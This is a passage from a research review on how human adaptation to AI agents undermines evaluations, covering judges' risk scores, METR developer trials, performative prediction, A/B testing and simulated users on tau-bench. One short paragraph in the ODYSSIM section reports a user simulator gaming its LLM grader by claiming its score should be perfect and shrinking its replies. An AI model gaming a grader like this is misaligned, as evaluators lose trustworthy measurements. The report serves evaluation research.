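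Collins also notes that the two descriptions differed in wording as well as in the number. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that people react to such words more than to the difference between 75% and 85%. The practice phase can't have taught recruiters much about that difference, because they saw the AI's advice with feedback on only eight applications. On average, the worse AI would make two mistakes on these and the better one just over one. So the experiment mostly measured how people respond to an announcement about an AI. This is the favourable case for forecasting in Lucas's sense, because the recruiters, unlike the engineer, knew the rule they faced.

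The rule would predict the change in how much time the recruiters spent, since they bore the effort themselves and the score did not count it. It is still unclear whether that change lowered accuracy.

### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a *risk score*, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to estimate what would happen if an algorithm chose which defendants to detain before trial. They found that the city could cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

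The simulation assumes that judges always follow the algorithm's recommendation, so its forecast depends on behaviour that no judge had ever shown. Two studies of courts that adopted algorithmic scores looked at what judges actually do with them, and the results are much less hopeful.

In 2011 Kentucky made it compulsory for judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used data on more than a million criminal cases to see what happened. Judges markedly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only a little, and this increase eroded as judges went back to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

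Virginia introduced risk scores at a later stage, the sentencing of people convicted of felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter sentences to low-scoring ones. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Part of the explanation is that young people get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and continued to do so.

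Here the partner's goals clearly differ from the evaluator's. A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old may know that the risk is high but think something else matters more. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken some of these choices for prediction errors. If so, better predictions could never have produced all of the forecast gain, because judges weren't trying only to minimise risk.

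The judges came to rely on the scores less over time, whereas the engineer comes to rely on the agent more as she gets used to it. In both cases a trial in the first months would give too favourable a picture. It is less clear why the judges' reliance fell. They may have learned that the scores left out things they cared about, which would be adaptation to the agent, or the attention that came with a new law may have worn off.

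Neither study directly tests the New York forecast. Kentucky and Virginia have different courts, and they used simpler scores than the forecast's machine-learning algorithm. Kentucky's law was also part of a wider criminal justice reform, so other things changed at the same time. The gap between the forecast and the results therefore reflects differences in the tools and the setting as well as the judges' behaviour.

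### Developers who won't work without AI

Adaptation can also interfere with the experiment meant to measure it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' estimates of the effect on their time were too favourable to AI by about 40 percentage points on average. They were free not to use AI on any task, so they look like the exception to the rule, partners who share the evaluator's goal but misjudge the agent. They may also have found the work more pleasant with AI and not minded taking longer.

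METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Both kinds of refusal remove the cases in which AI probably helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger.

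A reanalysis supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks are presumably more like the second group, but nobody knows how much AI would have shortened them.

The second trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150. METR (2026) judges from interviews and surveys that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that the lower pay contributed. A simple calculation shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose that a developer would do a task anyway, unpaid and with AI. If she submits it to the trial, she gets paid for her hours but has an even chance of having to do it by hand, which takes *r* times as long. Submitting it is worth her while if

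*p*(*r* + 1) > *w*(*r* − 1)

where *p* is the hourly pay and *w* is what an hour of her time is worth to her. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, which makes *r* = 10. At $50 an hour, anyone who values her time at more than $61 an hour would withhold such a task. At $150 the threshold is $183, and far fewer people would.

When AI saves little time, pay has little effect on whether developers withhold tasks. With *r* = 1.2, a developer paid $50 an hour would withhold the task only if she valued her time at more than $550 an hour. The pay cut causes selection because AI has become so useful, and it also increases the selection that AI's usefulness causes, so there may be no meaningful way to divide the selection between the two. METR could measure how strongly pay affects selection by varying pay at random within one trial,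 and it has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments.

Changed habits cause a further problem on the tasks that remain. A developer who has worked with AI for a year and then has to do without it is a poor stand-in for one who never had it. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In the notation used earlier, with *a*₀ as working without AI, the trial measures *V*(*a*₀, *h*(*a*₁)) instead of *V*(*a*₀, *h*(*a*₀)). If developers have lost practice or patience, the trial overstates how much AI helps, a bias in the opposite direction to the one from the missing tasks. Some developers also started working on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they recorded for a task were not comparable with those in the first trial.

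Some of them had also begun to choose different work that suited AI's strengths. For this reason, a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), conducted from February to April 2026, distinguished between speed and value. The median respondent thought AI made the work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis. AI doesn't speed up her analysis, but it lets her build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten. She now does 35 hours of analysis and builds five dashboards a week. This would have taken her 85 hours without AI, so she could truthfully say that she works 2.1 times as fast, although she does her old work no faster. A dashboard must be worth at least an hour of analysis to her, or she wouldn't build it now, and less than ten, or she would have built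 it before. Her output is therefore worth between 1 and 2.1 times what it was. Her choice of tasks is part of her policy, and an evaluator who holds it fixed will get an answer that depends on whether they use the old mix or the new one.

METR treats these opinions with caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgements, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR was also confident that two respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on several questions, and whose public work it could examine, had overstated their gains.

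METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant spent eight hours making the same model-training script run faster, with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone has an AI and nobody picks the task, participants no longer have the main reasons for refusing to take part or withholding work. The pilot also compares two agents, rather than an agent with nothing, which is the comparison that matters to a developer replacing an agent. But fixing the task prevents the change in task choice that showed up in the survey, and eight hours is long enough for people to learn how to instruct an agent but too short for them to stop checking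 its work.

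## Is it enough to test again after people have adapted?

A developer can correct a misleading score by releasing the agent, waiting until people have settled into new habits, and measuring again. This gives the score with adapted partners directly and needs no theory of how they behave. But if the developer then adjusts the agent, partners will adapt again, and the developer has to choose the adjustment using data from people whose habits formed around the previous version.

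### When deploying a model changes the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized this loop in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo (2025) later linked this work to Lucas in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, which treats the question of whether such predictions can be accurate as central to the Lucas critique.

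Let *θ* stand for a model's adjustable settings. The *distribution map* *D*(*θ*) gives the data that the developer would meet after deploying the model with those settings. It plays the part that *h*(*a*) has played so far, except that it describes the resulting data rather than the partner's rule. There are then two senses in which a model can be the best available. In the notation for agents, an agent *a* is

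- *performatively stable* if *V*(*a*, *h*(*a*)) ≥ *V*(*b*, *h*(*a*)) for every alternative *b*, so that no other agent would do better with the partners that *a* has produced;
- *performatively optimal* if *V*(*a*, *h*(*a*)) ≥ *V*(*b*, *h*(*b*)) for every alternative *b*, so that no other agent would do better with the partners that it would itself produce.

Re-testing looks for a stable agent, but a developer wants an optimal one.

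Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, point out that a model can perform well either by fitting the data as they are, which they call learning, or by shifting the data in its favour, which they call steering. The steering term in their equation is the same as the adaptation effect.

### How often should an agent ask for confirmation?

Suppose an agent asks its user to confirm *θ* actions an hour, and she gives each request an amount of attention *z*. Attentive confirmations catch mistakes, but frequent interruptions are increasingly costly, so the value of an hour is

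*θz* − *θ*²/2

In this made-up example, a new user's attention is *z* = 3, and once she is used to the agent it is *z* = 3 − *θ*/2.

With new users, the value is highest at *θ* = 3, where the test forecasts 4.5. After release, attention drops to 1.5 and the value is 0. The developer tests again and picks *θ* = *z*, which is always the best setting for users' current attention, *z*. Users adapt to that setting, and the process repeats.

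| Round | Attention in the test | Requests per hour chosen | Forecast value | Value after users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.53 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Re-testing settles at *θ* = 2, a stable point with a value of 2. But the value after users adapt is 3*θ* − *θ*², which peaks at 2.25 when *θ* = 1.5. The developer found that setting in the second round and then abandoned it, because users had become more attentive and the next test made extra requests look worthwhile. Each test treats attention as fixed, so it doesn't count how much one more request lowers the attention paid to all the others. At *θ* = 2 the forecast is exactly right, so the developer has no reason to suspect that a better setting exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers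 for this reason.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings, *γ* measures how sharply performance curves downward on either side of the best setting, and *β* limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of that curve. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the example, *β* and *γ* are both 1 and *ε* is ½, so the distance to *θ* = 2 halves each round.

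If attention instead falls as *z* = 3 − *θ*, then *ε* = 1 and the condition fails. Three requests an hour again scores best in the first test. Once the developer adopts that rate, users' attention drops to zero, the value is −4.5, and making no requests scores best in the next test. Attention then recovers to 3, three requests scores best again, and the cycle repeats forever, although one request an hour would be worth 1.5. The developer could stop the cycle by moving only halfway towards each new best rate. In this case that leads straight to the stable point at *θ* = 1.5, but the value there is only 1.125.

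Sometimes there is no stable point, because a test at any setting recommends a different one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome jumps when the setting crosses a threshold. The same can happen here if users read every request carefully when there are two or fewer an hour, but click through all of them when there are more. Two an hour is then the best choice, with a value of 4, but a test at two recommends three, and a test at three recommends none. A partner who switches abruptly from reading to skimming could easily produce a jump like this.

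When a stable point does exist, Perdomo and colleagues show that its distance from the optimum is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* measures how strongly performance responds to the data. This is reassuring only if people react weakly. In the first version of the example, with *θ* between 0 and 3, the limit is 3, the entire range. Perdomo's later paper constructs a stable predictor whose forecasts match outcomes perfectly after people respond to them, but whose error is at least as large as any alternative's would be if that alternative were deployed. So a developer's forecasts continuing to come true is not evidence that the agent is a good choice.

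The theory also assumes that people have no memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic framework treats each model as if it were the first one deployed. But a user who has learned to click through requests may keep doing it when there are fewer of them. If her attention stays at the 1.5 it fell to in the first round, the second round's setting is worth 1.125, half of what it would have been worth if the developer had started there. Re-testing will measure this lower value, but it won't show that the value would have been higher without the first release.

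### How long to wait

Companies usually evaluate product changes with an *A/B test*, which randomly gives some users the current version and others the new one. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* reports that these tests typically last several days or weeks, because longer tests tie up users and delay the next version.

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe experiments at Meta on a conversational assistant, where measuring the effect on users' engagement takes seven days. Because only a few such tests can be run, they built a score that ranks candidate versions beforehand by their responses to 4,832 fixed examples. In eight experiments run after they had fixed the method, covering 113 comparisons, the score never predicted a significant effect in the opposite direction to the one the experiment found. This is impressive, but the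 score is calibrated to seven-day results, so it can't show whether users respond differently after two months.

Suppose the reviewing engineer's catch rate drifts from 80% to 40%, closing half of the remaining gap every 30 days. The share of wrong outputs starts at 4% and climbs towards 12%, passing the old agent's 8% on day 30. The average over a seven-day test would be about 4.6%, and even in a three-week test the new agent would have a lower share of wrong outputs than the old one every day.

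People may take longer to adapt to a better agent, because its errors are rarer. An engineer who reviews 20 changes a week from an agent that errs 1% of the time will encounter an error about once every five weeks. She could need many months to learn how far to trust the agent, and the developer may have replaced it by then. How quickly she adapts also depends on how hard it is for her to change her habits, which a structural model can try to estimate.

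Old habits can also make a bad change look good. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) discuss a test on Microsoft's msn.com homepage that replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. Both increases looked like success, but the increase for the Mail button shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people clicked it expecting to reach Outlook.com, then tried the button next to it to see whether anything still worked. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more users.

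Researchers call an effect that fades in this way a *novelty effect*, and one that grows as people take up a feature a *primacy effect*. When either appears, Sadeghi and colleagues usually recommend running the test until the effect stabilises.

### Randomise whatever adapts

A longer test doesn't help if engineers can't adapt to each agent separately. Suppose the company randomly picks the old or the new agent to write each code change and doesn't tell the engineer which one wrote it. Each engineer then has to use the same policy for both agents. The agents' average error rate is 30%, so in the earlier model she catches 60% of errors, which leaves 16% of the old agent's outputs wrong and 8% of the new one's. Even after a year, the test would still show the new agent halving the share of wrong outputs, although a complete switch would raise that share from 8% to 12%.

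The company should therefore assign each engineer to one agent and keep her with it. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) makes the same point about websites. A company has to keep each user in the same group for weeks or months to learn how continued exposure to a personalised homepage changes people's visits. METR's developers worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others, and carried habits from one condition into the other.

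If engineers on a team pick up reviewing habits from one another, the company has to assign whole teams, which leaves fewer independent units and makes the result less precise. People who aren't users may also adapt. Google's advertising experiments assign users to different versions, and Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that these experiments cannot show how advertisers will react. Likewise, a company that randomly assigns recruiters to two screening agents will not learn how applicants would rewrite their applications if one agent became standard.

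It is also hard to keep people in their groups. Websites often recognise visitors by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so someone who deletes the cookie looks like a new user. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists this among several problems, including that the people who remain in a long test are not typical of those who began it. It cautions that such problems can account for more of a long-term result than the change being tested. An employer who assigns agents to named engineers avoids the cookie problem but can still lose engineers from the test when they change jobs.

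### Google's advertising experiments

The best precedent for measuring adaptation comes from search advertising. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied how the adverts people see today affect their willingness to click on adverts later. Users who see poor adverts learn to ignore them, which is known as *ads blindness*, while better adverts can make users more willing to click.

The researchers found that they could not answer the question by running an A/B test for longer. The direct effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and this variation can easily hide the slower, smaller effect of users' learning. They tried to correct for it with statistical models, but this failed, so they changed the experiment.

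Their first design adds a *post-period*. One group of users has the new system for several months while another keeps the old one, and then both groups get the same system. Any difference that remains must come from what users have learned. If both return to the old system, the comparison measures

*V*(*a*₀, *h*(*a*₁)) − *V*(*a*₀, *h*(*a*₀))

This is the effect of the new habits on the old system's performance, and it becomes available only after the treatment ends.

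The second design gives results along the way. Each day, a fresh random sample of users, drawn from a large pool that normally has the old system, gets the new one for that day only. The researchers compare them with the group that has had the new system from the start. Everyone in the comparison is using the same system on the same day, so seasonal changes affect both groups. The difference is

*V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₁)) − *V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₀))

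which is exactly the adaptation effect. Unlike a replay of old prompts, this design lets people with old habits react to what the new system does, so it holds their policy fixed rather than their actions.

After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and a single learning rate fitted the curves reasonably well. The studies typically lasted about three months. Showing more adverts had looked better in short tests, just as making more requests had looked better in the first test of the confirmation agent. On mobile phones the long-term effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of adverts by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

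The design would be harder to use with a coding agent. A search user probably won't notice that today's adverts follow a different rule, but an engineer who gets an unfamiliar agent for one day may well check its work more carefully than usual. The pool also has to be large, since twenty new engineers a day for ninety days comes to 1,800 people if nobody takes part twice.

Later methods are simpler. Sadeghi and colleagues keep the ordinary two groups, measure how each has changed since its first day, and subtract one change from the other. This is more precise, but it counts any seasonal change in the direct effect as learning. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) combines estimates from users who joined the test on different days. In simulations, its confidence intervals were half as wide as those from Google's design.

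To forecast the long-term effect from a test of one or two weeks, Simionato and colleagues fit a curve of the form

*γ* + *αe*^(−*βt*)

and take *γ*, the level at which it flattens out, as the long-term effect. (These letters are unrelated to those in the convergence condition.) The method works if learning begins at once and slows down smoothly. It would fail for an engineer who reads everything until she has seen fifty clean changes and then starts to skim. If she hasn't reached the fiftieth change when the test ends, the data are flat and the fitted curve shows no adaptation at all.

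People can also respond to a new system by leaving. Simionato and colleagues used click records from 41,768 users to simulate a streaming service that adds adverts between videos. They built in a short-lived rise in clicks and a loss of users. The gain was 0.32 in the first week, and the estimated long-term effect among those who stayed was close to zero, at 0.02. But the expected total over users' remaining time with the service fell by 0.70, because that time was shorter. The researchers chose the rate of departure, so the result shows only that this can happen. Still, measuring an agent's performance after six months only among the people who are still using it could miss such a loss.

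### Agents that nobody has deployed

A well-designed re-test shows how the deployed agent performs with the people who have adapted to it. If a randomly chosen group has kept the old agent throughout, the re-test also shows whether the new agent was an improvement. This evidence is more direct than any forecast, and it will reveal if a forecast was wrong.

To choose the next agent, a developer needs to know *V*(*b*, *h*(*b*)) for each candidate *b*, but the re-test measures it only for the agent in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable from that model's data alone, but to check whether it is optimal she has to know how every alternative would perform after its own deployment.

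If the confirmation agent has settled at two requests an hour and users give each one an attention of 2, at least three rules fit the data. Under the original rule, *z* = 3 − *θ*/2, the best setting is 1.5. If attention stays at 2 whatever the agent does, the best setting is 2. Under *z* = 1 + *θ*/2, practice makes users more attentive, and the agent should ask as often as possible. The developer could never learn which rule is right by collecting more data from users at the same setting.

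Her earlier rounds are more informative. She has seen an attention of 1.5 at three requests an hour and 2.25 at one and a half requests an hour. If she assumes the relation is linear, these two points determine the line, and she can calculate the best setting. Old tests are therefore more useful as evidence of how people respond than as starting points for the next adjustment. But this works because the versions differ in a single number. She couldn't use the line to predict attention for a new agent that writes different code and explains it in a different style.

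Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when existing records are enough to forecast the effects of a model that nobody has deployed. The records are generally not enough if the old model always makes the same prediction for the same kind of person, because the effect of the prediction can't be separated from the effect of the person's characteristics. Random variation in the predictions, among other things, can make it possible to separate them. In their simple linear case, without a correction that separates the two effects, the extra error grows with the square of the distance between the old and new models' predictions.

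The method assumes that a person responds only to the prediction she receives and not to the model behind it. A partner who adapts to an agent's track record violates this assumption, and random variation can then give misleading results. Suppose the confirmation agent randomly makes one request in some hours and three in others. Users get used to an average of two, so their attention is 2 in both kinds of hour, and the number of requests appears to have no effect on it. To see the effect, the developer would have to give different users different averages and wait for their habits to form.

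She can do this with whole agents too, by giving each candidate its own group of users. This would rank the candidates properly, and it may be worth doing with two or three. But with twenty candidates and a three-month wait, nineteen groups would spend those months working with an agent that the company will reject.

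## Can simulated users stand in for partners who adapt?

A developer with twenty candidate agents could test them on simulated users instead of on twenty groups of people for three months. A *user simulator* is a program, usually a language model, that plays the human partner, and it can work with all twenty candidates in an afternoon. But it can forecast performance after release only if it changes its habits as real partners would.

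### Copies of human play

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found this problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and try to serve as much soup as they can. Developers often train agents for such games by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Agents trained this way did very well with their copies but much worse with people, who didn't follow the routines the copies had learned.

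The researchers also recorded people playing together and trained a network to predict what a person would do in each situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Agents that practised with the clone did better with people than the self-play agents did, though the advantage was smaller with real people than with the clone.

A clone is a fixed policy by construction. It maps each situation to an action, and nothing an agent does over repeated games changes that mapping. It approximates *h*(*a*₀), with a human teammate as *a*₀, so an agent that trains with it learns to fit habits that people formed with other people. Training with a clone is still better than self-play, which assumes that people behave like the agent. The advantage may have shrunk with real players because, unlike the clone, they could adjust to an odd teammate.

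### A simulated customer

Language models have made simulated partners much more flexible. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests customer service agents for an airline and an online shop. In each of its 165 tasks, a language model writes the customer's messages, based on written instructions that describe the customer's goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent must follow the company's rules as it replies, looks up records and changes them. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the expected state, and the agent passes or fails.

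The simulator is a reduced-form model in the modern sense, even though it gives the customer a goal, which looks like a structural parameter. A language model fitted to text turns that goal into messages, without explicitly representing how much the customer minds typing, waiting or double-checking. The simulator can still answer messages that nobody anticipated.

The simulator also starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. It can react to a mistake, but it can't come to trust an agent after fifty good conversations or give up on one after three bad ones. Its policy *s* is therefore the same for every agent, and the benchmark measures *V*(*a*₁, *s*). A short trial with real people measures *V*(*a*₁, *h*(*a*₀)), which at least uses habits that people had with some agent, whereas there may be no agent with which people would behave like *s*.

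### Simulators compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose language models as the customer than with people. The rate was lower than with people for four models trained specifically to imitate them, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

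Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, and polite messages 49% of the time, compared with 15%. Simulators tended to volunteer details such as order numbers at the start. They were less likely than people to accuse the agent of anything and more likely to try another approach.

A simulator can sound unlike people and still predict fairly well how often the agent will succeed. GPT-4o scored 32 out of 100 for similarity to people in communication style, while different groups of people scored 87 against each other. But when Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates at each level, the rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people.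 The researchers also rewrote the instructions for another simulator, GPT-5-mini, to make it act more like a person. In a trial on 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its average error in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

The people in the study also judged success differently from the benchmark. They rated 71% of τ-bench's failed conversations as successful, and 33% of its passed conversations as unsuccessful or only partly successful. This matters for adaptation because customers decide how much to rely on an agent based on their own view of how it did. Simulators are a poor guide to that view. For the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher than people's, on a scale with at most five options.

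If a simulator's error were the same for every agent, a developer could still use it to rank them correctly. We can't tell from the study whether it is, because people worked with only one agent, but it seems unlikely. An agent that is good at getting missing details from customers will gain little from that skill when the simulator volunteers them. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

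### Which simulator, and which people?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The size of the difference is uncertain because each was run only three times, but a developer who updated the simulator between two versions of an agent could easily mistake a higher score for an improvement in the agent.

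The researchers then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work with the same agent on 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. This rate isn't comparable to the 67% to 76% above, because the 18 tasks were unusually hard. The researchers had chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in the agent's five attempts with a simulated customer. The simulated success rate on these tasks is therefore 50%, and the overall gap between simulated customers and American participants is only about five points.

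The gaps behind that figure are larger and run in opposite directions. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The first gap is partly an artefact of how the researchers picked the tasks, since an agent with a one-in-five chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. That doesn't explain the second gap, though that gap is based on only three tasks.

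Results also differed between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 points, though only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were that age. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

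The simulator's 50% is therefore about right overall for one group of Americans and ten points too high for the other. The two groups would also build up different experience of the same agent, so a simulator with a single policy can't represent both. Someone whose requests fail three times in five has more reason to check the agent's work, or to phone the shop instead, than someone whose requests fail half the time.

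### Closer imitation

Most language models are bad at playing impatient customers because their developers trained them to be helpful and agreeable. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to undo this by training a small model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including conversations with AI systems and psychology experiments. They then rewarded it for realistic behaviour on 23 tasks. On τ-bench, which was not part of the training, the simulator scored 93.2 out of 100 for reacting to the agent as people do, compared with 93.5 when groups of people were measured against each other.

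This score compares only how often certain reactions occur. If a reaction appears in a share *M* of the simulator's messages and a share *H* of people's, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

averaged over several kinds of reaction. Suppose that people complain in 8% of their messages, always just after a mistake, and that a simulator complains in 8% of its messages at random. It scores a perfect 100. Now replace the agent with one that makes half as many mistakes. People complain in 4% of their messages, the simulator still complains in 8%, and the score falls to 67. A test with a single agent, which is what Zhou and colleagues ran, cannot distinguish this simulator from one that complains for the right reasons.

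Rewarding realism also had side effects. In one task, where a language model graded the dialogue, the simulator learned to insert claims that its relationship score should be perfect. In another, its replies shrank to phrases like "I'm fine", which gave the grader few mistakes to count. The researchers largely fixed both problems, but only because they were monitoring the simulator's replies as well as its score.

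*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulators capture the full variety of users. The study took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, gave the same goals to 24 simulators, and sorted the conversations into 500 clusters by how the user behaved. It then measured the divergence between real and simulated users, which is zero if both fall into the clusters in the same proportions. For coding, the divergence was 0.03 between two groups of real users and about 0.25 between real users and the best simulators. For writing, the figures were 0.02 and 0.41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators for coding, produced more thanks and greetings than real users did, and fewer terse commands.

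Many simulators resembled one another more than any of them resembled people. The divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between two simulators. A developer who gets the same ranking from three simulators therefore has less independent confirmation than it seems.

Part of the gap that Mehri and colleagues measured between real and simulated users may come from the assistants rather than the simulators, because the real users talked to earlier versions of ChatGPT and the simulated ones talked to Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A simulator that closed the gap would be reproducing habits that people formed with the earlier assistants. More data on human behaviour gives a closer fit to the past, but that fit may not hold when the assistant changes, just as the Phillips curve fitted past data well until policy changed.

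### Replaying a session with a different agent

An engineer's recorded messages may not fit what a new coding agent does, so Kim, Wu and Kim (*SWE-WhatIf*, 2026) try to recover the reasons behind them. A language model reads the recorded session and lists what the engineer wanted, what would satisfy her, and what led her to raise or drop each request. If she objected when the old agent saved a change before testing it, a simulated engineer based on this list will object to a new agent that does the same, but not to one that tests first.

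This is closer to a structural model than τ-bench's customer is, because a simulated user with the same wants sends different messages to different agents. To test it, Kim and colleagues identified actions that users had objected to in 89 recorded sessions. They told one agent to avoid those actions and another to repeat them. They scored both agents on how many of the user's goals they met, with a penalty for needing more messages from the user. With the new simulator, the agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators, it won 51% to 56%, which is consistent with chance.

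The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows what the real users would have said to either agent. It shows that the simulated user has less to correct when the agent stops doing what she disliked, but not whether a real user would start to skim the better agent's work or give it more ambitious tasks. In about half of the replays, the simulated user also asked for something that the real user never asked for.

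The simulator ranked five models as coding agents reasonably well. Its order matched a ranking based on real users' sessions on nine of the ten pairs of models. An earlier simulator's ranking matched on eight, only one fewer.

In a further study, 16 developers read simulated replays of their own sessions with different agents. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them and 13% as not. Afterwards, 11 planned to choose models according to the task, and four planned to change how they steer agents. Once those four do, the simulators built from their old sessions will be out of date.

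Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user reads every action the agent takes, while a real one may only skim. If the reviewing engineer were simulated this way, she would keep reading everything however good the agent became. The simulation would miss the change that matters, which is that she may read less as the agent improves, and the developer would get the same forecast as if her behavior were assumed to be fixed.

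None of these studies follows the same people for weeks or from one version of an agent to the next. Seshadri and colleagues' participants had four conversations each, all with the same agent, and Kim and colleagues replay one session at a time. A company that keeps session records across an upgrade could test this more directly. It would build simulators from sessions before the upgrade, let them work with the new agent repeatedly, and compare their behaviour with that of the real users a few months after the upgrade. The simulators would need some way to learn from one session to the next.

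### Can a language model reason its way to the new behaviour?

The simplest way to add experience is to write it into the instructions, for example by telling the simulated engineer that she has reviewed fifty of this agent's changes and found no errors. This will work if a language model that reads about an experience responds like a person who has had it.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) conclude in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that subjects simulated with a language model are "less susceptible" to the Lucas critique than traditional simulations, which follow fixed rules. The model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people discuss prices, wages and bargains, and it can draw on this text to reason about an unfamiliar policy. Horton and colleagues accept that findings about people still need to be confirmed with human subjects.

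The strongest evidence on their side is in *General Social Agents*. It begins with a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Players who think more steps ahead ask for less. The researchers wrote instructions that described different depths of reasoning to language models, and found the mixture of instructions that best matched published results.

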